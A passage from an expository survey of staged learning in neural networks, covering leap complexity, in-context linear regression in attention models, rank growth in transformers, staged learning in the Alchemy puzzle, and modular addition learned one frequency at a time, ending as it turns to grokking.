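So far the difficulty of each stage has depended on how strongly a part of the target correlates with the input. Some parts have no such correlation until the network has learned something else. Suppose that an input consists of d independent random signs, each +1 or −1, and compare two targets that depend on only three of them:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃  and  x₁x₂x₃.

The network has to learn which three inputs matter. The input x₁ by itself is correlated with the first target, but no single input or pair of inputs is correlated with the second, so predicting the second target from x₁ and x₂ is no better than guessing.

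A simplified model of one neuron makes the consequence visible. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be its weights on the three relevant inputs, each starting at about 1/√d. To leading order, a term such as x₁x₂x₃ affects the neuron through the product w₁w₂w₃. If we leave out constants, the second target gives

dw₁/dt = w₂w₃,  dw₂/dt = w₁w₃,  dw₃/dt = w₁w₂.

These are the equations of a three-layer linear network near the origin, where the weights grow slowly. Growing from 1/√d to 1 takes √d − 1 units of time, which is 9 for d = 100 and 99 for d = 10,000. The first target's terms x₁ and x₁x₂ add a constant to the first equation and w₁ to the second. This makes w₁ grow immediately, which speeds up w₂, and together they speed up w₃. All three reach order 1 within about two units of time, however large d is.

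Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, express this difference as a number, the leap. The target is written as a sum of products, which can be listed in any order. For each order, we count the new inputs that each product introduces and take the largest count. The leap is the smallest value of this largest count over all orders. It is 1 for the first target and 3 for the second. For Gaussian inputs, the products are of Hermite polynomials, which play the role of powers, and a new input counts as many times as its degree in the product.

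Their conjecture concerns online stochastic gradient descent, which uses one fresh example per step. The number of steps should grow as d^max(Leap−1, 1), up to logarithmic factors. Each step costs about d operations per neuron, so the total time is of order d^max(Leap, 2). The table compares this with kernel methods, which use fixed features:

| Target | Leap | Steps for a neural network (conjectured) | Samples for a kernel method (at least) |
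|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | d³ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | d | d³ |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | d³ |

The simplified model accounts for the d² in the last row. The wait is about √d units of time, and the noise from single examples forces the step size down to about d^(−3/2), so training needs d² steps. Leaving out only the middle term, as in the second row, increases the number of steps by at most a logarithmic factor.

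### What is proved about leaps, and for which training

The conjecture covers fully connected networks of any fixed depth. It allows exceptions for special coefficients, since some leap-1 targets with such coefficients are known to be harder. The proof covers two-layer networks with a smooth activation function and independent Gaussian inputs. Its targets are built from nested products, each containing the previous one and adding a leap of at least two, which excludes the three-term staircase above. An earlier paper by the same authors treats leap 1 in very wide networks.

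Abbe and colleagues also changed the training. They trained the first layer while the second stayed fixed at tiny values, then trained the second. During the first phase, they projected the weights back whenever the weights grew too large. They proved that, under this procedure, the first layer picks up the relevant inputs group by group, and the number of steps matches the conjecture for the largest leap. For targets made of products of different inputs, they proved that the second layer can then fit the whole function.

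This establishes an order of learning inside the network, but not a staircase in the loss. The output stays negligible until the second layer starts to train, and by then the first layer has learned every relevant input. The evidence for visible stages comes from simulations that train both layers together. In one, with d = 100 inputs and 300 neurons, the target was a sum of four nested products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The test error fell in separate drops, after waits consistent with d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. In other simulations, with d between 50 and 400, the plateaus became clearer as d increased. It remains open whether the same pattern holds when a large leap comes before a smaller one.

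For random signs, algorithms that access the data only through noisy averages of its correlation with chosen functions need at least order d^Leap queries. This lower bound agrees with the conjectured total time when the leap is two or more. Online gradient descent is not strictly one of these algorithms, so the agreement supports the conjecture without proving that no faster training exists.

### Separated timescales along one hidden direction

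A target that depends on only one direction in the input can also have parts. In a single-index model, the target is φ(u·x), where φ is an unknown function of one variable and u is an unknown direction. In *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2023) split φ into Hermite components of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, which are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs. They propose that a wide two-layer network learns these components in order of degree.

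The stages here arise because the second layer learns faster than the first by a factor of 1/ε, not because training begins near the origin. The first-layer weights have length one throughout, and the output weights also start at ordinary size. The stages separate as ε goes to zero. The network fits the constant component at a time of order ε, the linear component at order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), and each component of degree l ≥ 2 at order ε^(1/(2l)).

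The ratio between successive times shrinks as the degree rises. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and constants left out, the quadratic component appears at time 0.03, the cubic at 0.10 and the quartic at 0.18. Berthier and colleagues saw well-separated constant, linear and quadratic stages at that value of ε, but simulating higher degrees took too much computation because ε would have to be much smaller. The later stages could therefore be easy to miss even if the theory is exactly right.

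They proved that a much smaller system of equations describes the wide network, and proved the learning order in several special cases. For the general case, they match approximate solutions on successive timescales, a method that is standard in physics but not rigorous, and they carry out the calculation only as far as the linear component. The order can also fail if the activation function lacks a component of some degree, because the network then never learns that part of the target. For example, a ReLU without a bias is half of x plus half of |x|, so it has no cubic component.

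The network learns the low-degree components first, and they help it learn the higher ones. The linear component turns the neurons towards u, and the network can then learn the higher components in a time that does not depend on the number of input dimensions. In simulations by Abbe and colleagues with 500 Gaussian inputs, a five-layer network stayed on a plateau when the target had only a cubic Hermite component, but avoided the plateau when they added a linear component in the same direction.

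### An order of learning without plateaus

In both results, learning some parts depends on having learned others, which was largely not true of the earlier linear models. In the two-layer linear network with aligned weights, a weak mode grows at its own rate from the start, whether or not the strong one is present. In the three-term staircase, how fast the weight on x₃ grows depends on the other two weights. With d = 100, the weight on x₃ starts growing at a rate of only 0.01. Extrapolating that rate would predict that x₃ is learned after about 90 units of time, but it is learned within two. Forecasting a new ability from small early signals would therefore require knowing what the ability depends on.

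How long a part takes to learn also depends on its prerequisites, not only on its strength. By the conjecture, a product of ten inputs takes about d⁹ steps to learn. If the target also contains the product of the first five, the number falls to about d⁴, and a full staircase of products reduces it to about d. Adding easier parts to the training data can therefore make a hard part feasible to learn, even though the hard part itself is unchanged.

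Stages are hardest to see in the case that is easiest to learn. Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons on the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where the input was 50 random signs. The first layer picked up all three relevant inputs in fewer than 5,000 steps, with no plateau from a saddle point. The dependence between the terms still gives them an order, but seeing it would require tracking the first-layer weights on each input or measuring separately how much of each product the network has learned.

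## Attention models that learn regression from context

The networks in the earlier sections each learned one fixed function, and each stage added a piece to it. An attention model can instead learn a procedure that infers a new function from each prompt. Language models often acquire this ability abruptly, as they form induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied a much smaller model in which the procedure is linear regression. They found that the model can learn this procedure all at once or one component at a time, depending on how it stores its weights.

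### What an attention head computes

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, represents its input as a sequence of vectors called tokens. In text, each token stands for a word or part of a word. An attention head passes information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key is a score, which determines how much of the second token's value the head passes to the first. Most transformers use a function called softmax to convert the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. An attention layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs.

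The attention scores depend on the key matrix W_K and the query matrix W_Q only through their product, W_KᵀW_Q. Theorists therefore often merge the two into a single matrix, which is easier to analyse. Real transformers keep them separate and use short key and query vectors of length R in each head, so the product has rank at most R.

### The regression task

Each prompt contains N examples and a question. Each example pairs a vector x_n of D numbers with an output y_n = w·x_n, and the question is a new vector x_q whose output the model must predict. Every prompt has its own random w, so memorizing one would not help. The loss is the squared error of the prediction.

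Zhang and colleagues used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and divides by N. They also set to zero some weights that the task does not require, and proved that gradient flow keeps them there. The examples then affect the prediction only through

β = (1/N) Σ y_n x_n,

which measures how strongly each input correlates with the output in this prompt. If Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, β is close to Λw when the prompt is long. The right answer is then βᵀΛ⁻¹x_q, so the model has to learn the matrix Λ⁻¹. It stores this matrix in its weights and takes only β from the prompt. It would therefore make systematic errors on a prompt whose inputs had a different covariance from those in training.

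### One merged matrix, one drop

With merged keys and queries, head i has a value weight v_i and a matrix U_i, and the model predicts

Σ v_i βᵀU_i x_q.

This prediction is linear in the D² products of an entry of β with an entry of x_q. If z lists these products, the model is a two-layer linear network with input z, one hidden neuron per head and one output. The matrices U_i form its first layer, and the value weights form its second. Both layers follow the two-layer equations of motion, with E[y_q zᵀ] as the input-output correlation and E[zzᵀ] as the input correlation, where E is the average over prompts. Because the network has one output, it has only one mode. The gradient vanishes only at the origin and on the set of best solutions, so there is no intermediate saddle point. From small initial weights, the loss stays level for a time of about (τ/‖Λ²‖) ln(1/w₀), where w₀ is the initial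 size of a layer, and then drops once.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance one, the prediction is σ(t) βᵀx_q at every moment of training, with

σ(t) = e^(2√D t/τ) / [(1 + (1 + D)/N)(e^(2√D t/τ) − 1) + √D/w₀²].

This is the familiar sigmoid. With four inputs and 31 examples, σ ends at 31/36, or 0.86. σ stays below one because an estimate from 31 examples is noisy, and shrinking the estimate slightly reduces the average error.

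When the inputs have unequal variances, the model's procedure also changes during the single drop in the loss. The combined matrix Σ v_iU_i points along Λ² on the plateau and turns towards Λ⁻¹ as the loss falls. For example, if one input has variance 0.4 and another has 0.1, the matrix initially gives the first input 16 times the weight of the second. By the end of the drop, for long prompts, the first input gets only a quarter of the weight of the second.

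Zhang and colleagues trained such a model with eight heads. As in other two-layer linear networks, the conserved quantity made the heads' matrices parallel, so the eight heads acted as a single head and the effective width rose only to one.

### Separate keys and queries, one drop per component

Now give each head its own key vector k_i and query vector q_i, with R = 1. The prediction is

Σ v_i (β·k_i)(q_i·x_q).

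The matrix U_i has become k_iq_iᵀ, which has rank one. With at least D heads, the sum can still equal any D × D matrix, so the model can compute the same functions as before. But each head now handles only one direction, and its contribution is a product of three small quantities instead of two. Gradient flow becomes

τ dv_i/dt = k_iᵀG q_i,  τ dk_i/dt = v_i G q_i,  τ dq_i/dt = v_i Gᵀk_i,

with G = Λ² − E[Λ̂²] (Σ v_jk_jq_jᵀ) Λ, where Λ̂ is the covariance of the inputs within a single prompt. G represents the remaining error.

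The eigenvectors of Λ, also called principal components, are perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary independently, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its eigenvector. Suppose the heads fit some subset of these components as well as possible and leave the rest unfitted. G then contains only the unfitted components. Heads whose keys and queries lie along the fitted components have zero gradient, and so do heads whose weights are all zero. There are 2^D such subsets, so the gradient is zero at 2^D different functions, or 16 when D = 4.

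Training from small weights visits only D + 1 of them. It starts with no components and adds them in order of variance, because the keys and queries of dormant heads grow fastest along the largest remaining component. To describe one such move, Zhang and colleagues assumed that a single head grows with its key and query exactly aligned to the next component and equal in length to its value weight v, while the other heads stand still. The equal lengths follow from conserved quantities when the weights start small. The whole system then reduces to one equation,

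τ dv/dt = λ²v² − cλ³v⁵,  with c = 1 + (1 + tr(Λ)/λ)/N,

where tr(Λ) is the total variance of the inputs. It has the same form as the equation for a three-layer linear network with one weight per layer. The wait is therefore about τ/(λ²v₀), where v₀ is the head's value weight at the beginning of the plateau, and the drop reduces the loss by λ/c. The reduction is an approximation that Zhang and colleagues support with simulations and an analysis of the plateaus, so it doesn't prove that training must follow this path.

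Their main simulation used D = 4, variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, prompts with 31 examples, and four heads. The formula gives these losses for the plateaus and the final solution:

| Components learned | Loss with 31 examples | Loss with very long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0 |

In all six runs, each from a different random start, the loss dropped four times, with plateaus close to the predicted values. At each drop, the key of one more head lined up with the next component. The scalar equation also closely reproduced the growth of the four value weights in the run that Zhang and colleagues examined in detail.

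The covariance of the inputs is enough to predict how far the loss falls at each drop, but predicting the timing also requires measuring the dormant heads. Suppose two heads are aligned with the same component and start at 0.02 and 0.01. By the time the larger one escapes, the smaller one has only doubled, to 0.02. Under the exponential growth of a two-layer network, it would have stayed at half the size of the larger one, and the two would have escaped almost together. Small random differences between heads thus lead to large differences in waiting time, and each wait also depends on what happened during the earlier ones. In the simulations, the later drops varied more in timing from run to run.

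The same differences between heads can create stages that do not correspond to anything in the data. When Zhang and colleagues gave four components variances of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, the model could still learn two components with equal variance at separate times, although some runs skipped a plateau. In contrast, a two-layer linear network with equal mode strengths learned all its modes in a single drop in the loss.

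### The procedure works before it is complete

On each plateau, the model performs principal component regression, which fits only the directions in which the inputs vary most. When prompts are long and the model has learned m components, it correctly predicts the contribution to w·x_q from the part of x_q along those components and leaves out the rest.

For example, let the components be the four coordinate axes, with w = (1, −2, 3, 1) and x_q = (1, 1, 1, 1). The right answer is 3, and the model predicts 0, 1, −1 and 2 on successive plateaus before reaching it. The second drop in the loss makes this prediction worse, even though it reduces the average error.

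A model can therefore learn a whole procedure in steps. After the first drop in the loss, it can estimate part of any new w from its examples, and each later drop extends the same calculation to one more component. This is possible because every component is handled by a copy of the same operation, and each copy is useful alone. The Sokoban network's search needs all its parts at once, so the regression result is no reason to expect that search to be learned in steps too.

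The merged and separate models learn the same function, but the merged model's loss falls in a single drop and the separate model's falls in D drops. Analyzing what a trained model computes would therefore not reveal how many stages it went through. The number of stages depends on how many components a single head can learn.

Heads with longer keys and queries fall between these two cases. Zhang and colleagues trained models on eight inputs, with keys and queries of length R = 1, 2, 4 and 8. With R = 1, the loss had a plateau before each of the eight components. With R = 2 there were four conspicuous plateaus, and with R = 4 only two. A head learns its first component slowly because its key, query and value weights have to grow together. Once the value weight is large, it speeds up the growth of every other key and query in that head, so the next components follow with a short plateau or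 none. Each conspicuous plateau therefore corresponds to a newly active head, which may learn several components.

Starting size matters more for the separate model than for the merged one, because the separate model's plateaus lengthen as a power of one over the size of the starting weights, while the merged model's lengthen only logarithmically. To show this lengthening, Zhang and colleagues varied the starting size from 0.1 down to 10⁻⁶ in the merged model, but only from 0.8 down to 0.02 in the separate one. At the largest sizes, both models lost their plateaus and the loss decayed roughly exponentially. Intermediate sizes gave loss curves that mixed plateaus with exponential-like decay, which Zhang and colleagues compare to the curves often seen when induction heads form.

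A drop in the training loss also doesn't show whether the model learned the procedure. In another experiment with merged keys and queries, a share of the prompts always used the same w, so the model could partly succeed by memorizing it. The training loss right after the first drop was lower when this share was larger. Zhang and colleagues separated the two kinds of learning by testing the model on prompts with the memorized w and on prompts with new ones.

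### Putting the softmax back

When Zhang and colleagues restored the softmax and repeated the simulations, the loss still dropped once in the merged model and several times in the separate rank-one model, with much slower training between drops. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) offers a possible reason for the similarity by showing that a softmax layer's output approaches that of a linear layer as the prompt grows. It uses this result to extend findings about training from linear attention to softmax attention. The argument is strongest for long prompts, and a prompt of 31 examples may be too short to rely on it.

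Theoretical studies still differ in whether they use merged or separate matrices. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) notes that the two forms can learn along very different paths, but analyses the merged form. Such work can show which procedure a model ends up learning, but not how many stages an ordinary transformer would go through to learn it.

### Diagonal attention weights

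Softmax changes how learning begins. When the keys and queries are near zero, softmax weights every token equally, so the head outputs a plain average of the values. The value weights can start learning from this average, while the keys and queries receive almost no gradient until the values have grown. In linear attention with tiny keys and queries, the head outputs almost nothing, so the keys, queries and values have to grow together.

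*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* proves that softmax transformers with any number of layers and heads learn in stages, provided that every attention matrix is diagonal and only the attention weights are trained. Because the matrices are diagonal, the transformer depends on its attention weights only through products of pairs, either a key weight times a query weight or a value weight times a weight from the output matrix W_O, which multiplies the values in each head. The diagonal linear network has the same product structure, u ⊙ v, but in the transformer the products enter a nonlinear function.

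As in the diagonal linear network, the weights start at a scale α that goes to zero. Each stage lasts for a time of order log(1/α), and the weights spend nearly all of that time near one saddle point. At most one new pair becomes active per stage, so at most one head in the whole transformer gains rank, and in that head the rank of either W_KW_Qᵀ or W_VW_Oᵀ increases by at most one.

The theorem assumes several properties of the training path that it would ideally prove. No two pairs may become active at the same time, each saddle point must be a strict minimum for the active weights, and small disturbances must not change where the weights end up after a drop. The researchers checked these conditions in a single head that learned to imitate another head of the same kind. With α = 10⁻³², they added noise to the active weights during the plateaus, and the weights quickly returned to their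 previous values. The theorem also excludes ReLUs, and it can fail for losses such as cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, because the weights may keep growing instead of settling.

The experiments on full-sized models drop nearly all of these restrictions. The researchers trained vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They used ordinary initialization, unrestricted matrices, cross-entropy loss and the Adam optimizer, and trained all the layers. Since the initial weights already had high rank, they computed the stable rank of the change in W_KW_Qᵀ and W_VW_Oᵀ from their initial values. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest singular value.

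The stable rank rose gradually during training and stayed low compared with that of the initial matrices. GPT-2, a small language model, showed the same pattern over three passes through a collection of Wikipedia articles. Reducing the initial weights of a vision transformer made its components grow more clearly one after another and lowered the final rank.

These results support incremental learning but are weak evidence for discrete steps. A matrix with singular values of 3 and 1 has rank two but a stable rank of only 1.11, so a new component can appear suddenly and barely change the stable rank. The stable-rank curves are also averages over all the heads in a layer, which would blur steps that happened at different times in different heads.

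### A cycle of focus and dilution

In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tracked both the attention weights and the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token. Their model has one softmax attention head between an embedding layer and an output layer, and all the weights start small. It learns to predict the next token in artificial sequences, where each token either repeats the previous one or is drawn at random from a fixed distribution in which one token is common and the others are about equally rare.

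Training goes through four stages:

1. In condensation, the embedding and output layers grow and become rank one, in directions set by the token frequencies. The query and key weights stay near their starting values because their gradient vanishes at the origin. The network approaches a saddle point where it predicts each token at its overall frequency, whatever came before.
2. In focus, the query and key weights grow exponentially, since they contain the only unstable direction at this saddle point. Every token pays more attention to the common one.
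3. In dilution, the growing attention changes the embeddings. The common token's embedding moves one way and those of the rare tokens move the other, which weakens the rare tokens' attention to the common token.
4. In the last stage, the embeddings grow in a new direction, which allows the network to tell the rare tokens apart.

The fourth stage depends on small irregularities in the data. If the rare tokens are exactly equal in frequency, the path can reach a point where nothing separates them to first order. Chen and colleagues analysed a three-token case in which the frequencies of the two rare tokens differ from equality by a small amount δ. The new direction then grows at a rate proportional to δ, so it takes a long time to emerge when the frequencies are nearly equal. Any instability that keeps the embeddings at rank one grows no faster than δ².

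The cycle repeated in a simulation with four tokens, which had frequencies of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01. After the network had separated the most common token from the others, the embeddings of the remaining tokens shrank, then grew again as the network learned the next one. Chen and colleagues analyze the stages of one cycle mathematically, each near its own critical point, but rely on simulations for the passage between these points. They hypothesize that the same analysis applies to the remaining tokens when the cycle repeats.

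A checkpoint from the focus stage would show a head attending mainly to the most common token, but this pattern fades as the embeddings change later in training. As with the coefficients that return to zero in diagonal networks, a structure can form quickly and dominate for a while, yet be missing from the finished model.

Chen and colleagues also trained the same simple model on Wikipedia text and on TinyStories, a set of short children's stories written by language models. They tracked the three most frequent tokens and three of medium frequency. On the Wikipedia text, attention from the word "continue" spread out, focused on the blank space, spread out again, and settled on the word itself. This resembles the predicted cycle, but the attention and embedding sizes of a few tokens don't establish that the overall loss on real text falls in matching steps. The analysis also leaves out multiple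 heads and layers, which would allow several cycles to overlap.

### Stages in learning a hidden structure

Some tasks let researchers identify what each stage contributes without examining the weights. Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, used Alchemy, a puzzle in which potions turn one stone into another. Each puzzle has eight stones, placed at the corners of a cube, and a potion turns a stone into one at an adjacent corner. The stones and the effects of the potions differ from puzzle to puzzle, so the transformer has to infer them from examples in the prompt. The transformer had four layers and about two million weights, and it chose its answer from 108 possible stones.

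In one version, the examples leave out one pair of opposite potions, which splits the cube into two disconnected halves of four stones. The model must predict what one of the missing potions does, so the answer is in the half that does not contain the starting stone. Saha and colleagues wrote the accuracy as a product of three probabilities: that the model picks one of the eight stones in the puzzle, that it then picks the correct half, and that it then picks the correct stone in that half.

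The model learned to choose among the eight stones within about 100 epochs, which by itself gives an accuracy of 1 × ½ × ¼, or 12.5 percent. Between epochs 100 and 240, it learned to pick the right stone within the correct half, while still choosing the half at chance. By about epoch 320, it had also learned to choose the correct half.

A shortcut in the puzzle explains why the order of the last two stages seems backwards. Every stone has a reward value, and a potion changes this value by only one level, so the values help identify a stone's neighbours. Two of the three neighbours are in the wrong half, so the model's choice of half temporarily fell below chance while it relied on the reward values.

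Saha and colleagues then tested the same saved checkpoints with the reward value of the starting stone hidden. The model now did better at choosing the half than at choosing the stone within it, which reversed the order of the two stages. Which skill appears to come first can therefore depend on small differences in the test.

They also found that freezing a single transformer layer soon after the first stage delayed the later stages, and sometimes kept them from occurring within the 1,000 training epochs. The later they froze the layer, the shorter the delay. This suggests the layers were already making progress towards the next stage while accuracy was level.

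The stages were sensitive to the training settings. In an initial search over seven learning rates, only 10⁻⁴ got the model past even the first stage. Saha and colleagues then ran 54 combinations of random seed, weight decay and minimum learning rate for every task. Only about 7 percent of the runs with missing potions reached the final stage. In two other tasks, the model either combined single potions into longer sequences (composition) or inferred the effect of a single potion from sequences (decomposition). The share of runs that reached the final stage varied widely:

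| Task | 2 potions | 3 potions | 4 potions | 5 potions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 30% | 48% | 70% | 30% |
| Decomposition | 100% | 44% | 30% | 13% |

The main accuracy curves come from the fastest successful run for each seed, so they show the stages of successful training. Failed runs also had stages but stalled before the end, and their accuracy curves alone cannot show whether they would have improved after 1,000 epochs. These experiments also do not test whether a saddle point caused the plateaus, since Saha and colleagues did not identify the circuits behind the stages.

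Successful runs consistently went from broad restrictions to exact answers, but in decomposition with sequences of five potions, some failed runs learned the last two stages in the opposite order. Those runs restricted their wrong answers to stones with plausible reward values but never learned to pick the right stone.

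## Modular addition, learned one frequency at a time

For modular addition, unlike the Alchemy puzzle, researchers know in detail how trained networks compute their answers. In one version of the task, a theory also predicts which part of the computation appears first. In another version, accuracy jumps after a long, gradual change inside the network.

The task is to add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p, the modulus. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

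### Adding numbers by adding angles

For p = 5, we can place the numbers 0 to 4 around a circle, 72 degrees apart. The number 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288 degrees. Their angles add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 2. This matches 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5, because a full turn doesn't change a position on the circle, just as adding 5 doesn't change a number modulo 5.

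A network can add angles by multiplying waves, because cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. It can then score each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The whole number k is the frequency, and it sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. For 3 + 4 with p = 5, the scores are:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
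| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Both together | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, by a margin of 0.69, and adding a second widens the margin to 2.5. Each frequency is useful on its own, like the components in the regression task, so a network could plausibly learn them one at a time.

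### Alternating Gradient Flows

Kunin and colleagues use Alternating Gradient Flows (AGF), a procedure they devised for two-layer networks in general, to predict the order in which the network learns frequencies. The network's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs f_i(x; θ_i), where θ_i contains neuron i's incoming and outgoing weights. Every neuron starts dormant.

A dormant neuron's output is too small to affect the other neurons. Its own training depends only on its utility,

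U_i(θ_i) = E[f_i(x; θ_i) · r(x)],

where r(x) is the residual that the active neurons leave and E is the average over the data. As in Neuron Pursuit, this is the correlation between the neuron's output and the remaining error. Near zero, the utility grows as the κth power of the neuron's length ‖θ_i‖, with κ = 2 for a linear neuron and κ = 3 for one that squares its input. If θ̄_i is the neuron's direction, gradient flow is approximately

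dθ̄_i/dt = ‖θ_i‖^(κ−2) · P∇U_i(θ̄_i),  d‖θ_i‖/dt = κ ‖θ_i‖^(κ−1) U_i(θ̄_i),

where P keeps only the part of the gradient that changes the direction. The neuron therefore turns towards higher utility, and grows faster the more utility its present direction has.

It becomes active when its length reaches one. Integrating the growth equation turns this into a condition on the accumulated utility,

S_i(t) = ∫₀ᵗ κ U_i(θ̄_i(s)) ds.

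The jump time is when S_i(t) first reaches a threshold c_i. For κ = 2 the threshold is ln(1/‖θ_i(0)‖), and for larger κ it is (‖θ_i(0)‖^(2−κ) − 1)/(κ − 2). A neuron that starts at length 0.01 has a threshold of 4.6 if κ = 2 and 99 if κ = 3.

AGF repeats four steps:

1. Each dormant neuron turns to increase its utility, and its accumulated utility grows.
2. The first neuron to reach its threshold becomes active.
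3. The active neurons follow gradient flow on the loss together, without the dormant ones, until the gradient vanishes.
4. The error that remains defines a new utility for the dormant neurons, which keep the directions and lengths they have reached.

The procedure ends when no dormant neurons remain or the loss is at a local minimum. Step 1 corresponds to the plateaus and step 3 to the drops. An active neuron can become dormant again in step 3, as coefficients can in the diagonal linear network.

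Kunin and colleagues prove that AGF agrees with gradient flow on general data only for that network. When the inputs to a two-layer linear network vary along the task's own patterns, AGF reproduces the sequence that Gidel and colleagues had proved. For other inputs, agreement with gradient flow is a conjecture supported by simulations. The evidence for the linear attention model and modular addition also comes from simulations.

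The length of the plateau is harder to predict when κ = 3. When κ = 2, as in two-layer ReLU networks, the share of the plateau spent turning vanishes as the starting weights shrink. When κ = 3, turning and growth slow down together, and turning takes up a substantial share however small the starting weights are. A formula that assumes the weights point in the best direction from the start therefore gives only a lower bound on the plateau's length.

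### The strongest frequency comes first

To apply AGF to modular addition, Kunin and colleagues choose a list x of p values and represent the number a by x_a, which is x shifted cyclically by a places. From x_a and x_b, the network must produce x shifted by a + b places. The list x is a sum of waves, and the size of the coefficient x̂[k] measures the strength of frequency k in it.

Each neuron computes (u·x_a + v·x_b)² w. Squaring the bracket produces the product of u·x_a and v·x_b, which is the multiplication that adding angles requires, along with two squared terms that the task does not need. For odd p, the initial utility is

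U = (4/p³) Σ |x̂[k]|³ |û[k]| |v̂[k]| |ŵ[k]| cos δ_k,

where the sum runs over the frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2 and δ_k is the mismatch between the phases of the four waves. No term mixes two frequencies. Each term multiplies three of the neuron's own coefficients, so spreading a neuron's weight is wasteful. If it divides its squared length equally between two equally strong frequencies, it gets only 71 percent of the utility of a neuron that uses one.

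The utility is highest when u, v and w are all waves at the strongest frequency in x, with matching phases. Kunin and colleagues also state that there are no other local maxima, but their formula implies that others exist. If a neuron is entirely at a weak frequency, moving a small amount ε of its weight to a stronger one reduces utility by an amount proportional to ε² and adds only an amount proportional to ε³. Some neurons should therefore settle on weaker frequencies from the start. These neurons grow more slowly, so the predicted order should hold when the coefficients are well separated, but random starting weights could change it when the coefficients are close.

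Six neurons with suitably spread phases can cancel each other's unwanted terms and fit one frequency exactly. The loss then falls by |x̂[k]|²/p, and that frequency's term disappears from the utility, so the next strongest frequency becomes the best target. This part of the analysis assumes that a whole group of neurons activates at once, whereas AGF activates them one at a time.

In the main experiment, p was 20, the network had 18 neurons, and x contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. The formulas give these values, where the last column is the minimum wait if the largest dormant neuron has length 0.01:

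| Frequencies learned so far | Loss | Next frequency | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.56 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 3 | 88 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.31 | 5 | 700 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0 | | |

Halving the coefficient makes the minimum wait eight times longer, because the utility depends on the coefficient's cube. The trained network learned the frequencies in the predicted order. When Kunin and colleagues ran AGF numerically from the same starting weights, its predictions closely matched the strength of each frequency in the network's output. This match supports AGF, but the predictions can't be computed from the data alone, because they depend on the exact starting state of every neuron.

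Most of these stages would not show up in the accuracy. After the first drop in the loss, the output is a single wave shifted by a + b places. Choosing the number whose code best matches that output would already give the right answer for every sum, before the loss drops two more times.

### When every frequency is equally strong

The predicted order depends on a special encoding, neurons that square their input, a squared-error loss, training on every pair of numbers, and vanishingly small starting weights. Most experiments instead use one-hot encoding, in which x is a single 1 followed by zeros. All its frequencies have the same strength, so nothing in the data determines which one the network learns first.

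He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained 512 ReLU neurons on this version with p = 23. Each neuron ended up with one frequency, and together they covered all 11. In the accompanying theory, which uses squaring neurons and small starting weights, the frequencies inside each neuron grow independently, and the one that starts out largest and with its phases best matched tends to dominate. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that if the starting direction is uniformly random, every frequency is equally likely to dominate a given neuron. So even someone who knew the finished algorithm couldn't predict from the data which frequency a neuron will learn.

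*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the ordering rule to sums of several numbers and to other operations, such as combining rotations and reflections of a triangle. For a sum of m numbers, the utility depends on the (m + 1)th power of the coefficient. Doubling a coefficient therefore multiplies the utility by 8 for two numbers and by 64 for five, which should separate the stages further. Longer sums also require a wider network, since the paper's construction needs six neurons per frequency to add two numbers and 96 to add five. For operations where the order matters, some pieces are matrices instead of single waves, and the theory favours smaller matrices even with one-hot encoding. The proof assumes that newly active neurons stay aligned with their piece, which Marchetti and colleagues observed but did not prove.

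These analyses describe the weights as waves from the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this assumes part of what needs explaining, and looks for the origin of the waves in the statistics of the training data.

### Grokking

If the training set contains only some of the pairs, a network can memorize their answers without learning to add. Its accuracy on the other pairs may jump long after its training accuracy has reached 100 percent, a phenomenon called grokking.

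In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied modular addition with p = 113 in a one-layer transformer. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The network soon fitted the training pairs, but reached nearly perfect accuracy on the rest only after about 10,000 epochs.

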